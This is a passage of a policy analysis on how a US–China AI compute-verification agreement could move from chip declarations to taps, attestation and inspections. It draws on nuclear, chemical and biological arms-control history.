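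Proofs alone won't reveal an undeclared run at a declared site, because the Prover would not offer one for it. The Verifier needs a way to make the Prover account for all its chips' time, such as Shavit's random snapshots or a tap on every cluster. If an inspector then finds a snapshot from the secret run, the Prover must either produce the real transcript or forge one. Shavit acknowledges that firmware can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, some chips would need an exemption, and a Prover could try to hide a run on them.

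Proofs alone do not address hidden sites or diverted chips, so Shavit's scheme has a third part, a directory that records the owner of every AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips. Governments would track each chip from the factory to its buyer, and the last known holder would be responsible for any that disappeared on the way. Shavit expects that the number of chips sold before the directory existed will limit how small a training run the system can detect.

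The inventory from the first stage is an early version of this directory, and the proofs can't replace it. The Verifier uses it to choose which chips to inspect and to work out how much computing time the Prover must account for. If 10,000 chips are missing from the list, the Verifier won't ask for their transcripts, and those chips could complete an undeclared run even if every proof the Verifier receives is valid.

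## How an agreement moves from one stage to the next

A stronger stage can begin only when engineers have a check that works, technicians have installed it, and the parties have a legal duty to use it. Governments can negotiate while engineers are still developing the check. Suppose a network tap needs two years of development and then one year of installation, and governments need two years to negotiate and ratify the right to use it. If engineers and negotiators start together, the taps are working after three years. If the negotiators wait for a finished device, it takes five. In the two extra years, one site could complete twelve undeclared 58-day runs.

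In nuclear verification, the politics usually took longer than the engineering. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026), who both come from nuclear weapons policy, say that technology did limit what states could check, but that the main obstacles were political, both at home and between governments. They expect the same to be true of AI.

### What the time estimates assume

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to achieve less in other areas, with verifiability moving from "no" to "maybe" for a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, and from "very limited" to "limited" for rules on AI-enabled weapons.

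Chips with built-in verification features would probably take longer. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the features would need four more years to become widespread enough. If the companies started in January 2027, the features would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

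| What would be ready | Estimate | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of rules on data-centre computing | Five years | Serious effort on hardware, software and policy |
| On-chip mechanisms, developed | 18 months to 4 years | The leading chip companies do the work |
| On-chip mechanisms, widespread | 4 more years | Development has succeeded |
| A prototype that proves selected training steps | About 3 years | Dense models only, without reinforcement learning |

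These are durations, counted from when somebody pays for the work, and they cover different things. The last row is for a prototype, while the first is for a whole system in which two rivals would have some confidence. The gap between the two can be large. Lucid Computing's testbed will spend 18 months on two servers, while an average site in the reference agreement has 6,250 servers.

The software may be ready sooner than these estimates suggest. Baker and colleagues note that progress in AI could reduce the work needed to prove mathematically that a chip design or program does what it should. Better AI will do less to shorten the time it takes to build chips and install devices in data centers.

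Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the tools first, then having world-class red teams attack them, and only then mass-producing them, because manufacturers and the best red teams have little time to spare. This order also avoids the expensive mistake of installing a million devices across every site with a flaw that could have been caught in a pilot on one rack.

Off-chip devices should be quicker to introduce than new chips, since technicians can add many of them to existing servers. But to tap all the traffic between AI chips, engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware that sits beside the chips or in the same package. Even simple devices take time to install. Baker and colleagues say precise checks might need a sensor or tap for every chip, although one per rack would do if the parties accepted larger errors. Each side in the reference agreement has 125,000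 eight-chip servers. If a crew at each of the 20 sites could equip 25 servers a day (an invented figure), the work would take 250 days, not counting the time to make the devices and let both sides examine them.

While they wait, the parties can rely more on interviews and whistleblower programmes, which Baker and colleagues consider unusually quick to set up because they need no new technology. A large AI project also has many potential witnesses. Meta's paper on Llama 3 listed 529 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. But AI is taking over more of the engineering, so a future secret project may need far fewer people. Interviews are therefore useful for the first few years, but they don't justify postponing the hardware.

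### Old chips in a growing fleet

New chips replace old ones faster than their working lives suggest, because the total keeps growing. Suppose that installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year and that every new chip can attest from a certain date. If the owners keep all their old chips, the old chips' share of the total after t years is:

old share = 1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ

This gives 40% after one year, 16% after two, 6% after three, and under 3% after the four years that Aarne and colleagues allow for deployment.

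A government could report at that point that 97% of its compute attests, and the figure would be true and not very reassuring. The agreement's threshold is a number of operations, not a share of the fleet, and a million old chips can still do 10²⁶ operations in 2.9 days. Better algorithms make the old chips more useful too. If algorithms improve threefold a year, this is how long 10,000 hidden H100s would need to train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation model:

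| Years after all new chips attest | Old chips' share of compute | Days for 10,000 old chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 290 |
| 1 | 40% | 97 |
| 2 | 16% | 32 |
| 3 | 6% | 11 |

Development time makes this worse, because companies keep selling ordinary chips until the new ones are ready. At the same growth rate, a fleet of one million chips grows to the equivalent of about four million in 18 months and 39 million in four years. A four-year development programme therefore leaves inspectors with roughly ten times as much old compute to account for as an 18-month one.

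The calculation also assumes that every factory takes part. If a tenth of new compute came from factories whose chips don't attest, then after three years about 16% of the fleet would be unable to attest, instead of 6%, and the share would never fall below 10%.

The parties could fit the old chips with taps and sensors, or they could destroy them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing one side's million chips in the reference agreement would cost $30 billion. A state that destroyed its old chips after one year would lose 40% of its compute, but if it waited three years it would lose only 6%. The million H100s also draw about a gigawatt, which their owners could use to run newer chips that do more work per watt. A treaty could sensibly set a retirement date three years after the first attesting chips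 go on sale, with inspectors watching the destruction. Only declared chips would be destroyed, so the first count has to be accurate.

### Dates and annexes

The simplest upgrade clause sets a date. For example, taps might become compulsory 24 months after the treaty takes effect, with no further vote. A government that wanted to avoid them would have to break its promise openly, whereas without a date it could let talks drag on. But engineers may not have the taps ready in time. The parties would then have to install something they don't trust or ignore their own deadline, which would make later deadlines easier to miss.

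A treaty can also let officials change technical details without going back to legislatures. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, governments can vote to phase out a listed chemical faster, and the change binds every party without ratification. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment that governments must ratify. New START had a narrower arrangement, under which a joint commission could agree on changes to the treaty's protocol and annexes if they did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

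An AI agreement would need at least that much flexibility. Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia designed new chips for the Chinese market after the United States restricted its exports, and they expect companies to keep adapting their products to the rules. A treaty that defined covered chips by model name would be out of date within a year or so. The threshold needs updating as well. The EU's AI Act allows changes to its threshold of 10²⁵ operations but, as Ansari notes, has no automatic formula for making them. The reference agreement could include a formula that divides the threshold by three every year unless both sides agree on another number.

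An annex is the wrong place for the decision to admit a rival's equipment in the first place. Moving from chip counts to taps on network cables would change a state's obligations by any reasonable reading, and a legislature that discovered the change in an annex might refuse to pay for it. The main treaty should therefore authorise taps, sensors and attestation in outline from the beginning, and the annex should say which device, how many and where. An upgrade clause for the reference agreement might then work like this:

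1. The treaty gives each side the right to install off-chip devices at declared sites once they pass a joint test.
2. The first test takes place 18 months after the treaty takes effect, and installation starts at 24 months if the devices pass.
3. If they fail, engineers repair them and repeat the test every six months.
4. Until they pass, each side may keep twice as many resident inspectors at the other's sites.
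5. If a state refuses to take part in a test, its refusal counts as a violation.

The fourth step discourages delay, because a government that dislikes foreign inspectors can reduce their number only by helping to finish the device. But it also means that a government that likes having inspectors in its rival's data centres gains from every failed test, so someone other than the two parties should decide whether a device has passed.

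### What counts as ready

Both sides would want to attack a device before relying on it, but they might not report what they found. A state that discovered a way to fool the tap would have reason to keep it secret, because it could use it later in its own data centres. A joint red team drawn only from the two governments' specialists could therefore pass a device that both governments knew how to defeat.

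Large rewards for independent teams that find flaws would help. Harack and colleagues suggest paying outsiders for this work, but the usual payments are too small. Baker and colleagues found that companies that pay for reports of flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. A government might pay far more for a secret way around a treaty. A $10 million reward would still be small compared with fleets worth $30 billion on each side.

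A good test would measure how often the whole system catches a staged violation, since no serious test could require a device to have no flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that any system has vulnerabilities unless it has survived years or decades of extreme scrutiny. If the system caught fewer than 90% of violations, its chance of catching 29 out of 29 would be under 5% (0.9²⁹ is 4.7%). Catching all of 29 hidden training runs would therefore be fairly good evidence of a detection rate of at least 90%. If the system missed one, it would have to catch the other 45 in a series of 46 to provide similar evidence.

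Those figures apply only to the tricks that the red team tried. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught the hardest disguise in their tests only 43% of the time, and an average that included easier disguises would have hidden that. The testers should apply the standard to each kind of disguise separately, and start again when someone invents a new one.

The test also has to treat the Prover as a possible adversary. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 trial in which AVERI, an institute that audits AI companies, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see. The method was also meant to keep the model's weights from the evaluators. Attestation and checks on redacted code protected both sides' secrets, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. The trial was progress towards protected testing, but AVERI still had to trust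 Google as part of the chain. In a treaty, the Prover would be in Google's position, so a system that succeeds as an audit could still fail a readiness test.

### Running old and new checks together

After a device passes, the parties should keep the old check for a while. Harack and colleagues point out that a cheater then has to evade both. Suppose that, in the reference agreement, a secret run has a 40% chance of getting past resident inspectors and a 20% chance of getting past new taps. While both are in place, it has an 8% chance of getting past both, assuming the two checks fail independently.

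The checks have to be independent for this to work. If the inspectors and the software behind the taps both rely on the operator's job log, one false log could mislead both. An overlap period is a good time to find such shared dependencies, because inspectors can compare what they saw in the building with what the taps recorded.

While the two stages overlap, the old and new checks will sometimes disagree. For example, the taps might report 2,000 chips with unexplained traffic at a site where inspectors noticed nothing odd. Baker and colleagues list responses to unclear evidence, ranging from asking for an explanation, through a focused investigation or more intrusive checks in one place, to a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties. The parties should agree beforehand which response applies to disagreements during the overlap, when badly adjusted equipment will cause many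 of the alarms.

Running two systems also exposes more secrets than running one, so hosts will want to end the old one. Lawfare notes that hosts can check what information a program will retain but can't do the same for an inspector's memory. That is a reason to withdraw the inspectors who read code once taps and recomputation can replace them. It doesn't apply to challenge visits, because ending all inspections when the devices arrived would make hidden sites harder to detect.

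An upgrade can also move a check earlier in a model's life. Harack and colleagues suggest that verification could start with finished training runs, when delay protects the Prover's secrets, and gradually extend to runs in progress and to plans. The parties could do this by shortening the delay in a cryptographic escrow.

### Exemptions that shrink

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will probably ask for some chips to be exempt from verification. Harack and colleagues suggest allowing a limited number of exemptions at first, for particular sites or jobs, and tightening the limit over time. They add that the share a country asks to exempt would be a clue to how much of its compute is used for military work.

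A percentage limit can look much stricter than it is. Suppose the exempt share falls from 5% to 0.5% over three years while the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year:

| Year | Exempt share | Fleet, in H100 equivalents | Exempt chips | Days to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 58 |
| 2 | 2% | 2,500,000 | 50,000 | 58 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 6,250,000 | 31,250 | 93 |

The share has fallen by nine-tenths, yet in the third year the exempt chips could still finish a run at the threshold in about three months. The treaty should set the limit in chip-days. A run at the threshold takes 2.9 million chip-days, so an annual allowance of half that, about 4,000 H100s running all year, would be too small to complete one within the year. Operators could still save the unfinished model and resume training in January. Inspectors would therefore need some assurance that no model leaves an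 exempt site or is carried over from one year's allowance to the next. Providing it would place nearly the same burden on the host that the exemption was meant to remove.

Reducing the demand for exemptions would be easier. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments avoid building AI data centres next to weapons laboratories and other sites where they could never admit a foreigner. They argue that a person learns little by walking past racks of AI chips but may learn a lot by walking past advanced weapons. Governments can follow this advice without anyone else's agreement, and choosing a different plot of land now costs much less than moving 50,000 chips later.

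### Who does the checking

The parties can also change who carries out a check, which Harack and colleagues call delegation. Inspectors from a neutral country might make the first visits, and the rival's own inspectors might take over once both sides are used to the procedure. To ease the change, the rival's inspectors could write reports from the start and place them in escrow, with their government allowed to open them only after a delay that shrinks each year.

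Harack and colleagues say the order could be reversed if no suitable third party exists yet. This seems more likely for the United States and China. An international agency would take time to set up, and Baker and colleagues point out that it would lack the intelligence services of a large state, which the Verifier needs to find hidden sites. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The choice affects the pace of later upgrades because two governments can adopt a new device as soon as they both accept it, while an agency with many members may have to persuade all of them.

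### The nuclear test limit, 1974 to 1990

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each side would measure the other's tests with earthquake sensors outside the testing country.

The sensors detected the explosions easily, but estimating their size in kilotons from the tremors was harder. The same explosion produces a stronger distant signal from the hard rock of the Soviet site in Kazakhstan than from Nevada. American analysts who used a formula based on Nevada therefore overestimated Soviet tests, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the limit. Under the treaty, the two sides would exchange geological data and the results of past explosions once both had ratified it. This data would have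 helped to correct the formula, but the United States would not ratify without better verification, so the exchange was delayed for years.

Scientists outside government acted first, when an American environmental group arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the Soviet test site. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), a first-hand account by three physicists, includes a 1986 photograph of Thomas Cochran, an American scientist from the group, with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov in Kazakhstan.

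In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment. Each would explode a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's specialists measured the explosion there. The Americans preferred a method that used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. Electrical pulses showed how fast the shock wave was crushing and shortening the cable, and a faster shock wave meant a bigger explosion. The experiment took place in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan that September.

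George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol in June 1990. It gave each side the right to make such on-site measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and to inspect those above 35. The treaty took effect that December, more than 16 years after it was signed but only three years after the governments agreed to the experiment.

This is the best precedent for a readiness test. Each side used its equipment on the other's territory, against a real explosion, before either had a legal duty to accept it. It also shows that a slow upgrade can come too late to be used. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, two months before the treaty took effect, so American specialists never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion. An AI treaty should not repeat the mistake over the geological data. Before ratification, the parties should exchange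 whatever the engineers need to calibrate a check.

### Chemical weapons, 1989 to 1994

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the next stage of verification into their agreement on chemical weapons. In September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, their foreign ministers signed a memorandum with two phases. In the first, each side would declare the size and general make-up of its stockpile by the end of the year, and then show the other some of its facilities. In the second, they would exchange much more detailed data and check it with inspections.

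The first exchange took place on schedule in December, three months after the signing. The second depended on progress towards a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, which negotiators finished writing only in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the United States and Russia did not settle the procedures for the second phase until January 1994. The detailed exchange and the inspections followed that year.

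The phase with a set date took three months, while the phase that depended on another negotiation took more than four years. The comparison is not entirely fair, since general figures are easier to provide than details and few agreements have to survive the collapse of one party. Still, an AI treaty that made attestation wait for a future global agreement would risk a similar delay.

### The IAEA after Iraq

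Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991, led to the third upgrade. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform that its staff called Programme 93+2, because they meant to finish in two years. They divided the proposals into measures that the agency could introduce under its existing powers and measures that needed states' consent. This allowed the agency to start on environmental sampling and other measures in the first group from 1995, while governments argued about the rest.

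The rest became the Model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare far more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours when they are already on the site.

The protocol's text was agreed six years after the scandal, and each state could then decide whether to accept it. The United States, one of the reform's main supporters, signed it in 1998 but did not bring it into force until January 2009, 12 years after the text was agreed. About 140 states now have it in force.

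The three cases had different causes: a quarrel over measurements, a timetable and a scandal. All three succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often upgrades succeed, and two of them depended on an unusual thaw between Washington and Moscow. Their slow pace should worry anyone designing an AI agreement. Apart from the first chemical exchange, even the quick parts took years, far longer than a 58-day run, so waiting for a scandal before negotiating would be a bad plan.

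### An exchange of experts

Panda and McKeon propose an expert verification exchange. Panda argues that AI researchers are doing badly needed technical work but may struggle to turn it into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions, which people from the nuclear field have experience doing. The piece also urges specialists to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening looks unlikely.

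The test-ban experiment offers some support for this. *Joint Verification Experiment* (Steiger, 2019) quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada. He was certain that the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, more than the monitoring procedures. That is one participant's opinion, but it fits the order of events, since private scientists had instruments in Kazakhstan two years before the governments held their experiment.

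Harack and colleagues want governments to let academics and civil society groups from all countries discuss verification, and to say explicitly that such talks are welcome. Official permission matters because an engineer who explains to a foreign colleague how to monitor an advanced chip may worry about export controls, and has more reason to worry when explaining how to fool the monitor.

An exchange could begin with an AI version of the 1988 experiment. Each country would set aside a rack of chips and run a publicly available model on it, so that neither had a secret to protect. The hosts would use the model to answer ordinary questions and hide 29 short training runs among them. The visitors would try to find all 29 with their own taps and power sensors, and then the two teams would swap roles. Before either government had signed anything, the test would show whether two suspicious teams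 can agree on what their instruments recorded, although one rack can't show that a method works on 50,000 chips.

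## When an early stage becomes permanent

The limit on nuclear tests, the chemical weapons memorandum and the IAEA's reform after Iraq all eventually reached a stronger stage, but other agreements have kept their first set of checks for decades. If the reference agreement also stayed at its first stage, the two governments would keep exchanging lists of chips, and neither would have a good way to find a secret 58-day training run at a listed site.

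### How a weak stage lasts

Governments usually accept limits on themselves because something has frightened them or their voters, and a first deal can relieve that fear. Suppose a serious AI incident leads the United States and China to exchange declarations. Both leaders say they have dealt with the problem, and the legislators who would have voted for inspections move on to other issues. The next stage may then have to wait for another incident.

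A party that prefers weak checks can also refuse to strengthen them. In an agreement between two states, both have to consent to an amendment, so the checks get only as strong as the less willing side will accept. That side may be cheating, or it may be ahead in AI. Daley observes that if a large lead in AI proves durable, advance warning weakens the leader's advantage, which gives the leader little reason to take part in monitoring. A state that wanted inspectors while it was behind may also lose interest after signing, once it has caught up.

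Companies and agencies adapt to the existing rules. Developers design data centres with no room for network taps and promise customers that no outsider will touch the cables. The national verification office hires people who are good at comparing lists. Even if none of them object to stronger checks on principle, the change becomes harder for them each year.

Officials may also read too much into a clean record. Suppose a government begins 70% confident that its rival is honest, and for five years the rival's declarations arrive on time and show no discrepancy. If the checks would expose a cheater only 5% of the time each year, a cheater gets through five years with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%. Assuming that an honest state never sets off a false alarm, the government's confidence should now be:

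0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.77) = 75%

Five years without a detected violation therefore justify a five-percentage-point increase in confidence that the country is complying. If the checks had a 50% chance each year of exposing a cheater, the same record would justify 99% confidence. A minister would hear "five years without a violation" in either case, and may not ask how likely the checks were to expose cheating.

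Finally, the money for better tools can run out. A research agency will struggle to defend its budget for a sensor that no treaty requires, and its engineers will find other work. When someone proposes the next stage, opponents can correctly say that the equipment isn't ready.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban of 1963 shows several of these processes at work, although the stronger treaty was probably out of reach that year. The dispute concerned underground tests, whose tremors can resemble small earthquakes. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to trace the negotiations over how many inspections to allow. The United States first used a figure of 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. It later treated 8 to 10 as sufficient to deter cheating, and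 Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work. Khrushchev would not go above three. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), a newspaper report from April 1963, describes a further compromise proposal, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years.

By then the two sides were only a few inspections a year apart. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The American judgment also rested partly on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions than experts had thought. Their estimate was much too high, but it was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

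Even a compromise on the number of inspections might not have produced a treaty that covered underground tests. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and Burr and Montford judge that their opposition in the Senate would have doomed an agreement. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. The negotiators in Moscow then reached agreement in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

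Later events are better evidence of lock-in. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban talks published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that campaigners had mobilised the public mainly around radioactive fallout. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout, testing continued out of sight, and much of the pressure for a complete ban disappeared. The weapons laboratories became used to testing underground. When Jimmy Carter tried to negotiate a complete ban in the late 1970s, they told him they needed periodic tests to be confident that stored weapons were safe and reliable.

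The Joint Chiefs had also set conditions in 1963 for supporting the limited treaty, including continued testing. The Kennedy administration thus secured the first agreement partly by protecting the testing that a second agreement would have to stop.

The treaty's amendment rule then protected the countries that still wanted to test. A third of the parties could force a conference on an amendment, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could each veto any amendment. A conference met in January 1991 to consider extending the ban to underground tests. Britain and the United States made clear they would block the change, so the other delegates settled for a procedural motion to keep the question open, which passed by 74 votes to 2. Later that year, a British delegate said in a United Nations debate that Britain would still need some underground tests.

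However, governments kept funding monitoring technology after the limited treaty, because they wanted to know about each other's weapons whatever the treaty required. Better monitoring was the Joint Chiefs' other condition, and by 2003, according to Burr and Montford, instruments could detect a test above one kiloton in any environment with high probability.

States signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, 33 years after the limited one. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999 (Arms Control Association, *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*), and it has still not entered into force. The 1963 treaty made a comprehensive ban harder to reach because it removed public pressure and gave the laboratories a way of working that they wanted to keep. It does not explain the whole delay, since Moscow and Washington were hostile to each other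 for much of that time and might have failed to agree anyway.

### Declarations without a protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons and has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, which now cover topics such as research centres, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. An official explained at a United Nations session in August 2025 that later review conferences have "urged" or "called upon" members to take part. In practice, a state can ignore the request.

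During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and companies. The talks stopped, and the voluntary declarations continued.

Participation has been rising slowly. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the BWC's meetings, counts 106 declarations in 2023, the first year with more than 100, and 113 in 2024. The convention has 189 members, so about 60% took part in 2024, 37 years after the first exchange. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) reports that 108 declarations for 2025 had arrived by 12 September of that year. The unit has four staff members, and the BWC has no other organisation to implement it.

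A higher count would not show that the declarations are true. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports doubts about whether they are complete and accurate. It also finds that few people analyse them and that many are not public. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from 1987 but left out its enormous secret weapons programme, so anyone who treated its declarations as evidence of compliance would have been badly misled.

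It's less clear that the declarations prevented a stronger agreement. Members began work on the protocol several years after the first exchange, so the declarations had not satisfied them. The protocol failed because a powerful government refused it, and no stronger deal was available for a long time after 2001. The BWC is therefore much better evidence that a few unwilling states can block a stronger agreement than that an initial one reduces the pressure for it, for which the evidence is weak.

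The obstruction continues under a rule of consensus. In 2022, members set up a working group to end what Italy's ambassador called a "21-year-old deadlock", and it has been drafting recommendations that include verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the text. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned references to legally binding verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls on biological materials and equipment as also deeply contested. Because agreement requires consensus, a state could hold up verification over a dispute about these controls.

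The group's last session is due to begin on 7 December 2026. Even if the group agrees on the draft, the BWC would still have no inspectors, because the draft proposes another working group to discuss what verification might involve.

### The small quantities protocol

In the third case, a stronger agreement was available, and some states still haven't accepted it. Since the 1970s the IAEA has offered a "small quantities protocol" to states with very little nuclear material and none of it in a reactor or similar facility. The protocol suspended most of the checks in the standard agreement, so the state did not have to submit an initial inventory and inspectors had no routine right to visit. The agency avoided sending inspectors to countries with little to inspect, but it also could not easily check whether a country still qualified.

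The IAEA's board closed this gap in September 2005. Under the revised small quantities protocol, a state must submit an inventory, inspectors regain their right to visit, and a country that has built or decided to build a nuclear facility no longer qualifies. But the board could impose the new text only on new applicants, because each existing protocol was an agreement that could not be changed without the state's consent. Nearly 100 states have a small quantities protocol, and roughly 20 of them still had the old version in the mid-2020s.

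Most of these countries probably have nothing to hide and few officials to handle the paperwork. Saudi Arabia was a more serious case. The board approved its old-style protocol in June 2005, three months before the reform, and Saudi Arabia kept the protocol while building its first research reactor. It didn't ask to end the protocol until 2024, and the full checks applied from the end of that year.

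An AI agreement could easily repeat this mistake if other countries joined. Suppose the parties exempted from inspections any state with fewer than 1,000 covered chips, and one such state later imported 50,000. If the exemption lasted until that state agreed to give it up, a developer could use those chips for a run that neither of the original parties would allow at home. The exemption should end automatically when the chips arrive, and the exporter should have to report the shipment.

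### Why delay could cost more in AI

A nuclear test ban became easier to verify between 1963 and 1996 because the instruments improved, while a one-kiloton explosion in a given type of rock still shook the ground just as hard. By contrast, the compute needed to train an AI system to a given level of capability falls every year, so some of the Verifier's work becomes harder even as its tools improve.

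The stock of hidden chips could also grow while the parties wait. Suppose one side's fleet grows 2.5-fold a year from 1,000,000 chips, and 1% of each year's new chips go undeclared, perhaps because they come from a factory the Prover controls. Suppose also better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year.

| Years in the first stage | Undeclared chips, in H100 equivalents | Days for them to do 10²⁶ operations | Days for them to match today's 10²⁶-operation model |
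|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 193 | 64 |
| 2 | 52,500 | 55 | 6 |
| 3 | 146,250 | 20 | Less than 1 |

The 1% leak is an invented figure, and good factory records could reduce it. But the growth comes mainly from the other two assumptions. Even a 0.1% leak would leave 14,625 chips after three years, enough to match today's model in about a week.

More countries and companies could also afford a dangerous training run. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million today. After three years of algorithmic progress, the same capability would cost about $5 million, even if chips got no cheaper. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the number of possible violators grows. They also warn that developers may learn to train models on consumer chips or on scattered machines with slow connections. An agreement that covers two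 states and one class of AI accelerator could then work as designed and still miss dangerous training in other countries or on other hardware.

Researchers disagree about how soon chip manufacturing will spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a few manufacturers may dominate for only about as long as it takes to develop and deploy on-chip checks, which is five and a half to eight years on the estimates it cites. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years and that nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier chips. They accept that this may change as less advanced chips become good enough to use in violating an agreement, but argue that a factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

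These views are compatible if manufacturing stays concentrated for several years and then spreads. In that case, hidden chips are a more urgent problem than a delay in installing taps at declared sites, because technicians can still find the chips at declared sites later. The parties could accept a delay of a year or two in the third stage if they had already finished an inspected count, but not if they were still relying on each other's lists.

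### What refusing a weak deal leaves

The risk of getting stuck is a poor reason to reject a first stage if rejecting it leaves the parties with nothing. That has happened at least twice. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would have needed no inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes how the Soviet Union rejected the proposal and said it would accept only a comprehensive ban. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons during 1961 and 1962, and in 1963 the Soviet Union accepted a limited ban. The American rejection of the BWC protocol had a similar result. The United States objected that the draft was too weak to detect violations, and 25 years later there is still no stronger protocol.

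Pressure for a treaty can also fade even if none is signed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the governments back to the test-ban talks. Within two years Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had lost power. If the two leaders had held out for a complete ban, their successors might have inherited no ban at all. The limited treaty also did some good by ending atmospheric tests by its three original parties. Burr and Montford cite a government study which estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

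Even a stage that seems useless can prepare for the next one. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on nuclear explosions for civil purposes, such as large excavations. It allowed inspections of the biggest explosions, but the Soviet Union never carried out one large enough to trigger an inspection. Yet the political scientist Nancy Gallagher called the treaty a "dry run", and the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev, quoted by UNIDIR, thought that it tested Moscow's willingness to accept intrusive checks and may have laid some of the groundwork for later ones.

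Baker made a similar case for building a limited verification system for AI first. Under the reference agreement, after three years each government would have seven successive declarations from the other, a legal right to ask about discrepancies, and officials who knew whom to call. If an incident suddenly made inspections acceptable, inspectors could set out for 20 known addresses within days, instead of first having to ask where the data centres were. Declarations can also calm the competition while they last. Panda and McKeon warn that governments find it hard to stop thinking about worst cases when a technology is this consequential. A partly checked list at least gives them firmer information to plan with.

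This reply is a convincing argument for signing a weak first stage. In only one of the three historical cases, the small quantities protocol, could states have had a better deal by asking for it. The reply is much less convincing as a defence of whatever terms are on offer. Kennedy could have signed the limited treaty without protecting underground testing, if the Senate had allowed it, and the IAEA could have written its early protocols so that the board could revise them. Negotiators should accept a weak first stage but examine closely any term that would make the second harder to reach, such as a permanent exemption or a promise never to admit inspectors to a type of site.

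### Safeguards and the evidence for them

An expiry date can force governments to negotiate again, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is one case where this worked. The NPT took effect in 1970 and was to last 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. UNIDIR finds that members' complaints about nuclear testing had little effect for the first two decades. As the decision approached in the 1990s, the nuclear powers wanted an extension, and the other members could ask for a test ban in return. In 1995 they extended the NPT indefinitely, alongside a commitment to finish negotiating the ban by 1996. This took 25 years, and members can't use the deadline again because the extension has no end date.

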